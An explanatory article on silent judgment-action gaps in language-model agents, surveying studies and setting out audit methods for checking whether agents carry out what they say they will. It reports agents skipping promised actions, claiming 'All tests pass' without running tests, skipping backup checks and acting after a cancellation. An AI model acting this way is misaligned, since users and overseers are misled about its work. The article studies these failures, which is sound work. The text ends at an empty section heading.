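# When an AI agent concludes that it should act and then silently does not

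## What it means for an agent to conclude that it should act and then not act

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading a description of a situation, writing text, and acting through tools such as a file editor, a search engine or a customer database. In its writing, the agent sometimes concludes that it should take a particular action, such as running the tests, warning the user or stopping. It usually then does so. A judgment-action gap occurs when the agent could have acted on its conclusion but did not. The gap is silent if the agent also gives no reason and does not report the omission.

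A developer described a clear example on OpenAI's community forum, in a post titled *GPT-4.1 sometimes says “One moment…” / “Hang tight…” but never calls a tool*. The developer had connected GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, to about ten tools. When asked for help with a missing network drive, the model replied that it would now look for a way to restore "your M drive" automatically and would otherwise guide the user through a quick fix, ending with "One moment please!" The response contained no request to use a tool, and its status was "stop", which marks a response as finished, so the user was presumably left waiting for a repair that had not started.

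The failure was intermittent but happened more often with certain inputs. The developer could reproduce it in OpenAI's own Playground, a page for trying out models, which suggests that the developer's code was not the cause. Others replied that they had seen the same problem. In *LLM failling to call edit file tool*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user complains that the agent makes a plan, says it will edit the files, and then ends its response, so the user has to ask three or more times. Forum complaints don't show how often the failure occurs, and GPT-4.1 is long superseded, but the drive case is simple enough to show all the parts of an agent at work.

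### The loop, the scaffold and the transcript

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a loop with five steps. An application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model may answer with a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and supplies its inputs. For a question about the weather in Paris, the model would call a weather tool with "Paris" as the location. The application then executes the call, sends the result back, and receives either a final answer or more calls.

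The model never executes anything itself. The scaffold, the software around the model, passes it observations, executes its tool calls and decides when its turn ends. The model can output a sentence promising to look for a repair or a call to a diagnostic tool, but the scaffold executes only the call and just displays the sentence. In the drive case, the scaffold received only a sentence. If it had prompted the model to continue, the model might have made the call a moment later, which is one reason to learn how the scaffold works before blaming the model. The status "stop" doesn't prove by itself that the model made no call, so one has to check the output for a call. Nette's *Tool Calling (Function Calling)*, documentation for a PHP framework, warns that Google's Gemini returns that status even when its answer contains a call.

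Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer or action and that the user may never see. The transcript is the full record of a run, with the instructions, reasoning, messages, tool calls and results. The sentences in it that matter most here are stated judgments that an action is warranted ("I should run the tests") and commitments to take one ("I will run the tests now"). The promise about the M drive was a commitment, which normally implies the judgment too. Saying that an agent "concludes" something means only that its transcript contains such a sentence. Whether the sentence helped produce the behaviour is a separate question, which researchers call faithfulness.

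### Four conditions

A silent judgment-action gap meets four conditions:

1. The agent stated that an action was warranted.
2. The action was available to it.
3. The agent did not take the action.
4. The agent neither gave a reason for not acting nor disclosed that it had not acted.

Suppose a coding agent has repaired a function that reads dates. It writes, "I should run the tests before I hand this over." It has a test command available but never uses it, and it ends with the message, "I have fixed the function." This is a silent gap. Changing one detail of the example at a time shows what each condition contributes.

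Without the sentence about the tests, the agent may still have been careless, but it has not departed from any conclusion of its own. Replacing that sentence with "I could run the tests" would not make this a judgment-action gap, since it only names an option. An instruction from somebody else would not make it one either. In *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), agents played the strategy game Civilization VI with a playbook that advised them to check every 20 turns how close each player was to victory. The agents checked only every 30 to 75 turns. This is a failure to follow guidance, and it is a judgment-action gap only where the agent itself wrote that a check was due.

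Suppose the agent has no test command, or the test server is down. *AgentRx* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, has separate categories for requests that no tool can serve and tools that the agent cannot reach. Neither situation is a gap, because the agent could not have done what it said it should. But it could still have told the user. If it wrote "I should mention that the tests did not run" and then did not mention it, that omission is itself a gap.

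If an agent concludes that it should run the tests and does so ten steps later, it has acted, but late. Whether an action counts as missing therefore depends on how long one waits for it. Some conclusions include a deadline, as when an agent concludes that it should verify a backup before deleting the original. For the rest, the natural deadline is the end of the run.

If the agent ends by writing, "I have fixed the function but have not run the tests," the user still has untested code and the agent still has not done what it concluded it should do, but the omission is no longer silent. The omission is also not silent if the agent gives a reason for it, even only in its chain of thought ("this changes a comment, so the tests would add nothing"), although a user who sees only the final message won't see that reason.

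The drive case meets the conditions fairly well. The model committed to act, made no tool call and gave no explanation. Availability is the weakest point, since the post does not list the ten tools and perhaps none of them could restore a drive. But the model had promised to start by looking for a way, and the developer reports that the tools work when the model calls them.

Stopping, refusing, asking and warning all count as actions, even without a tool call, and they appear differently in a transcript. A question or warning must reach somebody to count. An agent does not warn the user by writing "I should warn the user that this erases the backups" in its chain of thought. An agent that concludes it should stop and then makes another tool call has also failed to act, even though its log contains an extra action. The same is true of an agent that concludes it should refuse a request and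 then fulfils it.

The four conditions do not concern motive. People also fail to act on their intentions, for reasons psychologists have studied at length. An agent may skip a test run because it is disposed to disregard such steps (misalignment) or merely because it cannot carry them out reliably (a capability failure).

### Failures that look similar

An agent can reach a wrong judgment and act on it faithfully. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found such cases among agents playing poker. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, put its chance of winning at 42% and the price of staying in at 16.7% of the pot. It restated a rule under which it should raise whenever the first figure exceeded the second by more than five points. It then concluded that it should call, contrary to the rule, and did so. Of 653 wrong decisions that Wang could break down,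 218 were of this kind. When the agent had to label its decision explicitly, its action contradicted the label in only 0.7% of decisions. That rate may not hold for longer tasks, because the label and the action in Wang's game appear in the same short response, whereas a coding agent may have to keep to a conclusion over dozens of steps.

Replanning is a separate case, in which an agent drops a stated action because new information has made it unnecessary, impossible or unwise. For example, the coding agent might learn that a server tests every change automatically and write that it will therefore skip its own test run. Agents do not always announce that they have replanned. These cases are hard to classify because the new information may be the only sign that the agent no longer held its original judgment.

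If the agent issues the test command and the command crashes, the agent has acted, but the action failed. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) makes the same distinction in its taxonomy between an "Action Mismatch", where the agent picks an action that contradicts its reasoning, and an "Execution Failure", where a tool meets an error while running.

An agent that writes "All tests pass" without running any tests falsely claims to have acted. It can do this without ever having concluded that it should run them. If it had also written that it should run the tests, the transcript contains both faults, and an auditor should record both. The false claim is worse for the user, who might have asked about the tests if the agent had skipped them without claiming they passed.

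An agent may also do something that it has just called wrong. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples from a grid maze in which the model chooses a direction that it correctly reports as blocked when queried separately about the same position. This differs from a judgment-action gap, in which the agent fails to do something it concluded it should do. The two can be hard to distinguish. An agent that says "Deleting these logs would be wrong" and then deletes them has done something it called wrong. If it says "I should stop before deleting these logs" and then deletes them, that is a judgment-action gap, because stopping was the warranted action.

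### Four research terms for four comparisons

Researchers have several names for a mismatch between what a model knows or writes and what it does. The names refer to different measurements, so a rate reported under one name cannot be substituted for a rate under another.

| Term | Compared with the action | What else a count may include |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing-doing gap | Correct knowledge | Knowledge that the agent did not state during the task |
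| Belief-action gap | Information decoded from inside the model | Decisions about which the agent wrote nothing |
| Reflection-action gap | A written plan | Sensible changes of plan |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | Written reasoning or a written conclusion | Actions taken against the reasoning, as well as actions left out |

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) uses "knowing-doing gap" to describe models that cannot use knowledge they have. In its example, OpenAI's GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food in the dungeon game NetHack, although it correctly called such food very dangerous when asked. This example alone would not meet the first of the four conditions, because the model was answering a separate question, not making a judgment during the game.

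In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured knowledge and action in the same response. Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, had to choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown payoffs. It was told to calculate a score for each button by a standard method, which favours buttons that have paid well or have seldom been tried, and then to act on the scores. The researchers counted the model as "knowing" when its calculation correctly identified the button with the highest score, which happened 87% of the time. When the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). This is close to a judgment-action gap, but the test counts only correct conclusions, and an agent can also fail to act on a mistaken one.

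*PaperGuide* (2026) applied the same test, with three buttons, to a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and got very different results. The model reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps, and in those steps it chose the correct button 41.6% of the time. Choosing at random among three buttons would be correct a third of the time.

For the belief-action gap, Okcu and colleagues used no written judgment at all. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, to estimate where in the maze the model "believed" itself to be, and they inferred from its past moves how much it valued each position. The gap is the value that the chosen move gives up:

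R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

In this formula, a is the move the model made, a′ ranges over all four possible moves, T(s, a) is the position reached by making move a from s, g is the inferred value of that position, and E averages over the positions that the probe considers likely. Across 3,194 decisions by the open model gpt-oss-20b, the mean gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. Part of the gap may be error in the estimate, because after reasoning the probe's best guess of the location was right for only 13.1% of the positions held back for testing.

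The reflection-action gap is a measure from the Civilization games. Andrews and colleagues checked the commitments that agents wrote in a planning diary against the next ten turns, giving a full point for an executed commitment and half a point for a partial one. The four model families scored between 48.2% and 65.8%. Despite the measure's name, a higher score means better execution. The researchers note that it cannot distinguish poor follow-through from appropriate replanning.

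*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a taxonomy of failures built from systems of several cooperating agents. One of its categories is "reasoning-action mismatch", which *LumiMAS* (2025) describes broadly as inconsistency between reasoning and behaviour. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) matches this category to two of its own, "Undrawn conclusion" and "Asserted capability". Its category closest to a judgment-action gap, judging by its name, is "Detection without consequence", but the paper matches that to MAST's "incorrect verification". Other studies judge the reasoning against a known right answer. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025), a study of agents that operate mobile phones, uses "execution gap" only when the reasoning points to the correct action.

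### Why the gap matters

People supervise agents partly by reading what they write. Suppose an agent writes in its reasoning, "I should confirm that the backup restores before I delete the original", and the next entry in the log is the deletion. A reviewer who reads the reasoning may well believe that the agent checked the backup. If the backup is sound, the result will not correct that belief, because the task succeeds just as it would have with the check.

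*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about plans under another name, the "Plan Declaration-Execution Gap". Success at the task does not show whether the agent followed its plan. On a set of simulated household tasks, the researchers gave three models' declared plans to an ordinary step-by-step agent and checked whether its actions matched every checkable step in the declared order. Depending on the model, 21.5% to 27.4% of runs passed. The check is strict, and many of the departures were no doubt harmless. But someone who saw only the plan and the result could not tell a skipped safeguard from a harmless shortcut.

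## Reading what the agent concluded

An auditor first reads the agent's transcript and marks the sentences that count as conclusions. How the auditor does this can affect the result more than the agent's behaviour does. In Wang's poker study, a model appeared to contradict its own conclusion in about a quarter of decisions when the conclusions came from a search for phrases, but in about one in a hundred when they came from explicit labels.

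### A scale of commitment

Sentences about a possible action differ in how firmly they bind the agent. Four levels are enough for most transcripts:

| Level | Sample sentence | Coding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Option | "I could run the tests." | The agent names an action without coming down in favour of it. Do not count this as a conclusion. |
| Stated judgment | "I should run the tests before I hand this over." | The agent comes down in favour of an action of its own. Count it even if the agent never says that it will act. |
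| Commitment | "I will run the tests now." | The agent says that it will take a particular action. Note any deadline or condition. |
| Promise | "I'll run the tests and send you the results." | The agent makes a commitment in a message that reaches the user. Note who received it. |

The most important distinction is between an option and a judgment. An agent that considers five ways to fix a bug will name at least four that it does not use, and an auditor who counts each of those as a judgment will report four gaps that don't exist. "It might be worth running the tests" is a borderline case, and it is safer to treat it as an option unless the agent later concludes that it should run them. This approach will miss some real judgments, but the ones it counts will be harder to dispute. "The tests should be run" doesn't specify who should run them, so it counts as a judgment if running them is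 the agent's job. "You should run the tests" is advice to the user and doesn't count.

A promise differs from other commitments because somebody else may rely on it. A user who expects test results from the agent may not run the tests themselves. If the agent writes "I'll tell the user about the backups" in a chain of thought that the user never sees, it has made a commitment but not a promise. Since a broken promise does more harm than a neglected judgment, it makes sense to report a separate rate for each level.

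*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed rules for the top of the scale. It studies promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow morning" from a chatbot without a scheduler. Its rules include vague promises ("I'll keep an eye on it") and exclude statements of ability ("I can help you set reminders"), advice ("You could set a phone reminder") and politeness ("Feel free to ask anytime"). An auditor can adopt all of these. But the rules count only promises of action after the agent's turn ends, so they also exclude "Next, I'll read the config", which is an ordinary commitment in an audit for judgment-action gaps. An auditor who used the rules unchanged would overlook an agent that says "I'll run the tests now" and then stops.

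For each conclusion, the auditor should copy the exact words and note the action, who is to take it, and any condition or deadline. The auditor should do this before looking at the log, because anyone who knows that the tests never ran will be tempted to read "could" as "should". Tang and colleagues take a similar precaution by withholding the list of the agent's tools from the model that extracts promises, so that feasibility cannot affect what it extracts.

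### Hard cases

"If the build fails, I should roll back the release" is a judgment that applies only if the build fails. The auditor records the condition and drops the case if the condition is never met. "If this were a live system, I would run the full test suite" implies that the system is not live, so the auditor has nothing to count.

An agent that promises to act may first need an answer from the user. Tang and colleagues gave four small open models a scheduling tool and examined the promises that the models could keep only by calling a tool. The models made 16.4% of these promises without the call. But in more than half of those cases, the model was waiting for an answer, because its reply mainly asked for a missing detail, such as "What time tomorrow would you like me to remind you?" Counting these replies more than doubled the rate, which was 7.6% without them.

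Agents also write on behalf of other people. If an agent drafts a cover letter containing "I will follow up next week", the promise is the applicant's. When Tang and colleagues ran their extraction model over chat logs from 2023 and 2024, human checkers reviewed 49 of the statements it had flagged as empty promises and confirmed only 7. Most of the others were lines in stories, emails or role-play that the user had requested, or remarks about what the reply would cover.

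The same problem is less obvious in coding agents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, extracted intentions from the records of real programming sessions, and some of the extraction errors came from plans that the agent was describing rather than proposing. An agent that summarises a design document may write "first migrate the database, then switch the traffic" with no intention of doing either. Likewise, "The contributor guide says to run the tests" only reports the guide's contents. The agent makes a judgment when it adds "so I should run them".

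Agents often change their minds in the chain of thought. An agent that writes "I should run the tests. Actually, this changes only a comment, so they would add nothing" has concluded that no test run is needed. The audit should use the agent's position when the action is due, but keep the earlier sentence in the record, marked as withdrawn. A conclusion is withdrawn only if the agent says so in words. If the agent moves on to another file without doing so, the conclusion still stands, and this is the case the audit is meant to find. If the agent writes only "Never mind the tests", it has withdrawn the conclusion without giving a reason. Such cases belong in a separate count, because a reader cannot tell whether the agent learned something or merely dropped the matter.

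An agent cannot release itself from a promise in private. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests this in group chats. In one episode, Alice asks an assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, the assistant promises to, and a colleague, Bob, then tells it not to. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, working under an explicit policy, messaged Alice, learned that she still needed the room, told Bob, and booked it when the agenda was ready. If it had dropped the booking because Bob said so, Alice would have kept relying on the promise. A promise should therefore stay open in the audit until the person who received it releases the agent. An agent that tells this person it will not act has still broken its promise, though not silently.

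### Extracting conclusions at scale

A person can apply these rules to a few dozen transcripts, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had 5,851 sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. At that size, some of the reading has to be automated.

Searching for phrases such as "I should", "I'll" or "let me" takes the least compute and gives the same result every time, but it ignores context. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used such phrases, along with a passage's position in the session, to pick out about 30,000 passages that might contain a plan. A language model then found a stated intention in only 27.4% of them. Phrase matching also misses judgments worded differently, such as "Best to run the tests first", which a search for "should" will not find. Tang and colleagues estimate that about 14% of the replies in the chat logs that their model flagged for an empty promise contained none of their cue words.

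A language model can read in context, and a researcher can give it the same rules as a human coder. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 and checked its work by hand on 50 passages. Of the 171 intentions it extracted, 33 were not in the text, and it missed at least one clear intention in 9 of the passages. The invented intentions, some of which the model inferred from the agent's description of a fix, are the more serious problem for an audit. If the agent never said it would do something, the log will often show no such action, so the model's mistake looks just like a gap between intention and action.

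A reader that is accurate on one kind of transcript may not be accurate on another. Tang and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol as their reader. On replies from their own benchmark, human annotators agreed with 94% of its judgments that a reply contained a commitment, although it found only 69% of the replies that did. With the same instructions, it was right about only 7 of those 49 empty promises in the chat logs. One reason is that the researchers had deliberately filled half of the benchmark sample with flagged replies, whereas the reader flagged fewer than three empty promises per thousand replies in the chat logs. When empty promises are that rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces more false cases than true ones. An auditor therefore has to validate the reader on a sample of the transcripts being audited.

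Two readers may also apply different standards to the same text. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to a wrong answer after receiving a hint that pointed to it, and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Phrase matching found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. Phrase matching followed by a panel of three models found one in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%. Much of the difference came from reasoning that mentioned a hint without clearly relying on it. Readers may disagree in the same way about whether an agent concluded that it should take an action or only mentioned the action.

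Using a model to read the text is not very expensive. Young paid $48.99 for the Sonnet judgments, about half a cent each, while phrase matching was free. The two methods also work well together. Tang and colleagues sent the model every reply with a cue word, plus a random sample of the rest. This cut the number of replies it had to read from 49,368 to 8,563 and still let them estimate what the cue words had missed. But a model's output can be unusable. Andrews and colleagues lost 7 of the 35 diary entries they had selected from their Civilization games because a program could not parse the model's labels.

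The remaining method is to have the agent label its own decision, for instance by ending its reasoning with the line "DECISION: call". A program can read this line without interpreting any prose. However, the method does not work on existing transcripts, and it records conclusions only where the designer thought to ask for one. An agent that realises halfway through a task that it should warn the user may have no label for that conclusion.

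Asking for a decision may also change what the agent does. An agent that must write down a choice may consider it more carefully, or make a choice it would otherwise have left open. Psychologists have found that asking people about their intentions can change their behaviour. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own work. The game's playbook required agents to keep a planning diary, so the study measures how well agents carry out plans they were asked to make. A simple check is to run some tasks with the label and some without, and compare the actions.

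### Wang's poker study

Wang published the study in May 2026 and later revised it substantially. It simulates Texas Hold'em poker. At each table, one model played all four seats, with different instructions for each. In one seat it had to give its move with no reasoning, in another it had to reason step by step and label its decision, in the third it had to play in a "tight-aggressive" style, and in the fourth it received a decision rule. The main runs lasted 200 hands, and every player began each hand with 10,000 chips. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and, in the revised version, DeepSeek-Reasoner.

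For every decision the simulator computed a reference action from two numbers. Equity is the player's chance of winning, which the simulator estimated by playing out the unknown cards at random 500 times. Pot odds are the price of staying in as a share of the pot after paying it:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

With 15 chips in the pot and 10 to call, the pot odds are 10/25, or 40%. The reference action is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than five percentage points above them, and call in between. This fixed rule is only a benchmark, since the best possible strategy would also account for how the opponents play.

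Wang then distinguished two ways an agent might go wrong. Its stated decision might not follow from its own figures and rule, or its move might differ from that decision. To examine the reasoning, Wang had agents write four labelled lines before each move: their equity, the pot odds, the rule and the decision.

#### One hand through both parsers

In a hand from the first version of the paper, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25. Under the rule, it should have raised with any equity above 0.30. It calculated that threshold correctly, but wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" it, labelled its decision a call, and then called.

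The label parser extracts "call" and marks it as consistent with the move. But the agent should have raised according to its own numbers, so the failure happened between its reasoning and its conclusion.

The phrase parser instead searches the prose for wording such as "should raise" or "best to call" and takes the last match. Haiku wrote that a call was profitable, that a raise was not justified, and that the correct decision was to call. Neither sample phrase appears, so a parser limited to them would return nothing and the hand would drop out of the count. The phrase parser found a conclusion in only 51% of Haiku's decisions and 76% of Gemini's. If Haiku had added, "With a stronger hand I should raise", the parser would have taken "should raise" as the conclusion and reported a mismatch with the action, even though Haiku's decision and move were unchanged.

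#### What the two methods found

The phrase parser reported a mismatch between conclusion and action in 26.4% of the decisions it could read for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. With explicit labels, the rate was 0.7% for Haiku and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, and the first version gives 1.8% for Gemini. Wang concludes that the higher figures are largely an artefact of how the conclusions were extracted, and the size of the drop makes that convincing for this game.

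Some earlier reports of such mismatches may still be right. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to score how well poker agents' actions matched their reasoning, from 0 to 2. In a simplified form of poker, the average scores ranged from 1.53 for the small model Qwen2.5-3B to 1.87 for GPT-4.1-mini, which was grading itself. These averages don't give a failure rate, because 1.85 could mean that 15% of responses lost one point or that 7.5% lost two. But in the paper's example from Qwen2.5-3B, the model called folding optimal and then raised. This is a real failure to act on a conclusion, and Wang did not test models that small.

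#### Where the errors arose

The first version of Wang's paper attributed 65% of Haiku's errors to misapplying a rule that it had stated correctly. That figure came from a run of 50 hands, and the revised version replaces it with a roughly even split between misapplied rules, poor equity estimates and borderline cases. The split was different for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Of the 466 errors that Wang could classify, 51.5% came from poor equity estimates, 40.1% were borderline and only 8.4% came from misapplied rules. DeepSeek-Reasoner sometimes stopped before writing its labelled lines, so its figures cover only the 62% of its responses that were usable, compared with 95% for Haiku.

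When Haiku misapplied the rule, it erred towards caution 99.5% of the time, typically by calling when it should have raised based on its own numbers. Arithmetic mistakes would have gone in both directions. When Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand, the share of decisions that misapplied the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. Hedging therefore seems to explain about half of these errors.

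Haiku may instead have been overruling advice that it had never accepted, much as an agent can quote a contributor guide without adopting it. The prompt supplied the rule and required the agent to copy it onto a labelled line. The rule is also crude, and a good player might have reasons to call where it requires a raise. Supplying the rule did little on its own. The Haiku seat that received it matched the reference action in 54.6% of decisions, compared with 53.1% for the seat that gave its move without reasoning.

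The seat that reasoned and labelled its decision reached 61.0% with Haiku. With the other two models, the corresponding difference was one percentage point or less. The request for a label may have changed how Haiku played, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because that seat differed from the unreasoning one in two respects. Wang accepts that the longer four-line format may also alter behaviour.

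The low mismatch rates come from an easy test, since the agent writes its label immediately before its move. The agent must also move every time, so it can make the wrong move but cannot skip one the way a coding agent can skip its tests. Commitments to act many steps later are probably harder to keep, since Oota and colleagues found that agents followed long plans much less often than short ones.

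## Checking whether the action followed

After copying out a conclusion, the auditor looks for the action in the log. This is quick in a poker game, because the player has to move at once. It takes longer when a coding agent writes "I'll test this once the refactoring is finished" and then makes two hundred more tool calls, several of which run tests of some kind.

### Matching a conclusion to the log

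Tang and colleagues break a commitment down into six parts: who owes the action, to whom, on what condition, what the action is, when it is due, and what would release the agent. The auditor can fill these in before opening the log. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, for example, the assistant tells Alice, "Once the agenda is final, I'll book Maple for Friday," where Maple is a meeting room. The booking is due once the agenda is final and is useless after Friday. The assistant no longer owes it if Alice or someone she has named calls it off.

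The action needs a target, which here is the room and the day. The study counts the promise as kept only if the assistant calls the booking tool with the promised details after the agenda is final. A booking made before then counts as early. Tang and colleagues apply a looser test to promised reminders, accepting any call to a suitable tool regardless of its inputs, so an agent that promises a reminder for 9 am and sets it for 9 pm would pass. The looser test can find agents that did nothing, but to learn whether an agent did what it said, the auditor has to compare the inputs too.

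The same command can also serve different purposes at different times. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of coding agents, most of them instructed to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. Under the study's rules, running a new test before the first edit counts as reproducing the bug, and running it after the edit counts as validating the patch. Running tests that were already in the repository counts as neither. With rules this explicit, the labels from two researchers and the program that applied the rules agreed almost perfectly on 320 actions (kappa 0.99, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). So if an agent writes "I'll test my fix", a test it ran before the fix doesn't count as doing so.

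A command in the log shows that the agent tried to act, but the action may have failed. In a simulated household task from Oota and colleagues, the log contains "put pillow 1 on sofa 1" and then "move pillow 1 to sofa 1", probably because the simulator rejected the first wording. An agent can also try to act without the attempt appearing in a log of executed calls. In 349 runs in one setting tested by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls as plain text, which the scaffold could not execute. The auditor should therefore check the full transcript before deciding that an action is missing.

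An agent that says "I will run the tests now" should run them within a step or two. When the wording sets no deadline, the auditor can wait until the end of a short run, but in a run of thousands of calls this would allow almost any delay. Long runs need a fixed window, ideally the period the agent was planning for. The window is best chosen before the auditor sees any results, because a longer one can only raise the rate of follow-through.

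Some actions get done in part. "I'll run the tests and update the changelog" is really two commitments, and the auditor can score them separately. An agent that says it will convert twelve files and converts nine has partly executed a single commitment, and the record should include which three are missing. For plans with several phases, Liu and colleagues keep different kinds of departure apart by giving each its own score:

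- Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at all. An agent that skips reproduction and validation gets 2/4, or 0.5.
- Order is the share of phases that first occur in the right sequence. An agent that does all four but starts reproducing the bug before reading the code gets 3/4.
- Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that the plan does not contain.

Coverage is the relevant score for missing actions. The plans in this study came from the scaffold's instructions, so a skipped phase does not by itself show that an agent concluded it should act and then didn't. But the same scoring works for plans that agents write themselves.

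### Replanning or dropping

An agent that does not do what it said may have had a good reason. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990), a paper on rational agency, sets out when an agent can drop a goal. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff) summarises two versions of these conditions. A "fanatically" committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent with a "relativized" commitment may also drop the goal when the reason for it no longer holds. These conditions correspond roughly to an action becoming unnecessary, impossible or unwise.

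An auditor can apply them in five steps:

1. **Did the action fall due?** If its condition never arose, leave the case out.
2. **Did the agent do it in the window?** If so, record it as executed or partly executed. If the agent did it afterwards, record it as late.
3. **Did anything new and relevant appear between the conclusion and the deadline?** This could be a tool result, an error or a message. If nothing did, the agent dropped the action, or changed its mind if it gave a reason.
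4. **Did the new information make the action unnecessary, impossible or unwise?** Judge this only by what the agent had seen at the time. If it did not, the agent dropped the action.
5. **Did the agent respond to the information?** It may have said so, or done something else that makes sense only in light of it. If so, the agent replanned. If not, mark the case as unresolved.

Suppose a coding agent writes "I will run the tests now", opens a configuration file, and finds that the tests would write to the company's live database. If it then asks the user for a test database, it has replanned, even if it never mentions the skipped tests. If it moves on to editing the documentation, the case is unresolved, because the agent may have noticed the danger or may have lost track of the tests. If the file had contained nothing about databases, moving on to the documentation would have counted as dropping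 the action. The unresolved cases can be numerous, so it makes sense to report the rate of dropped actions both with and without them.

An agent replans only if it responds to new information, so one that never had the means to keep a promise has not replanned when it fails to keep it. The information may be wrong, and an agent that drops a booking because of an unchecked claim has still replanned, though carelessly. In the promise study, a colleague sometimes tells the assistant that the action is impossible, for instance because the room is closed on Friday. The assistant has a tool for checking such claims, but without an explicit policy, four of the six models used it in at most 35% of these episodes.

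The study also includes episodes in which nobody cancels anything, so there is almost no reason to replan. Without an explicit policy, Llama 3.1 8B still failed to carry out its promise in 64% of these runs, GPT-6 Luna in 36%, and Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B in 8% each. A few of the failures were reasonable. One type of request asked for an announcement without giving its text, and some models asked for the text instead of posting the announcement, which counted as a failure.

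The low figures for Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma are less impressive than they look. When Alice herself cancelled the request, Qwen3.5 9B carried it out anyway in 69% of runs. In one run, it said it understood and would not book the room, then booked it a few turns later. An agent that never drops a task would follow through perfectly but be unable to replan, so a test of follow-through should include cases in which the agent should stop.

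### CivBench

Andrews and colleagues measured follow-through in Civilization VI, a game in which players found cities, research technologies and compete with rival civilisations, sometimes for more than 300 turns. The agent plays through 76 tools that return text, and it has to request information that a human player would see on the screen, such as a rival's score. Each game costs between $31 and $229 in model fees, which may be why the study has only 23 games that were played to an end under fixed settings with complete logs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played eight each, Gemini 3.1 Pro played six and Kimi K2.5 played one. The agents won three of the 23 games.

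Each turn, the agent fills in a diary with five fields, including one for concrete actions over the next five to ten turns. A sample entry includes "T89: found city at (15,25)", which gives the turn, the action and the place. This is easy to check against the log unless the agent founds the city somewhere else, such as three tiles away. Someone then has to decide whether the agent partly followed its plan.

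Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted 142 commitments from 27 diary entries and labelled each one as executed, partly executed or not executed within the next K turns. The researchers combined the labels into their reflection-action gap score, on which higher is better:

RAG@K = (executed + 0.5 × partly executed) / all commitments

Suppose an agent makes 12 commitments, executes 5, partly executes 4 and does nothing about the other 3. Its score is (5 + 4 × 0.5)/12, or 58.3%. An agent that executed 7 and ignored 5 would get the same score, so the counts are worth reporting too. The first agent fully kept 41.7% of its commitments and at least started 75%.

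| Model | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.6% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| All three | 40.8% | 57.7% | 63.4% |

The scores cover three of the four model families, because Kimi's single game supplied too few commitments. The main result uses a ten-turn window, the longest period the diary asks agents to plan for. Doubling the window to 20 turns added only 5.7 points to the overall score, so most of the missing actions were not just late. After 20 turns, agents had done nothing about 27.5% of the commitments and had only partly carried out another 18.3%. Claude gained the most from the extra time, so its low score at ten turns is partly due to slowness.

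The ranking of the models means little because their confidence intervals overlap, the researchers did not choose the diary entries at random, and six of the seven entries lost to unreadable labels came from GPT-5.4. Haiku's labels look sound. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the commitments and agreed with Haiku on 92% (kappa 0.87).

But, as the researchers caution, the score also penalises sensible replanning, so the real rate of dropped actions is probably lower than the score suggests. Among the unexecuted commitments, "Found second city" may have become impossible if a rival took the site, and "Build campuses in new cities" applies only if the agent has new cities. "Check victory progress", however, takes one tool call, and it is hard to think of anything in the game that would make it impossible or unwise. An agent that writes this and does not do it for ten turns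 has most likely dropped it.

Agents generally neglected this check, although the playbook advised it. Depending on the model, they averaged only 3.7 to 10 checks per game. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat from a rival at least 20 turns before the end. In 8 of them, the agent never checked during the last 20 turns. The paper does not show that checking would have prevented any of these defeats.

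### Plans that agents declare

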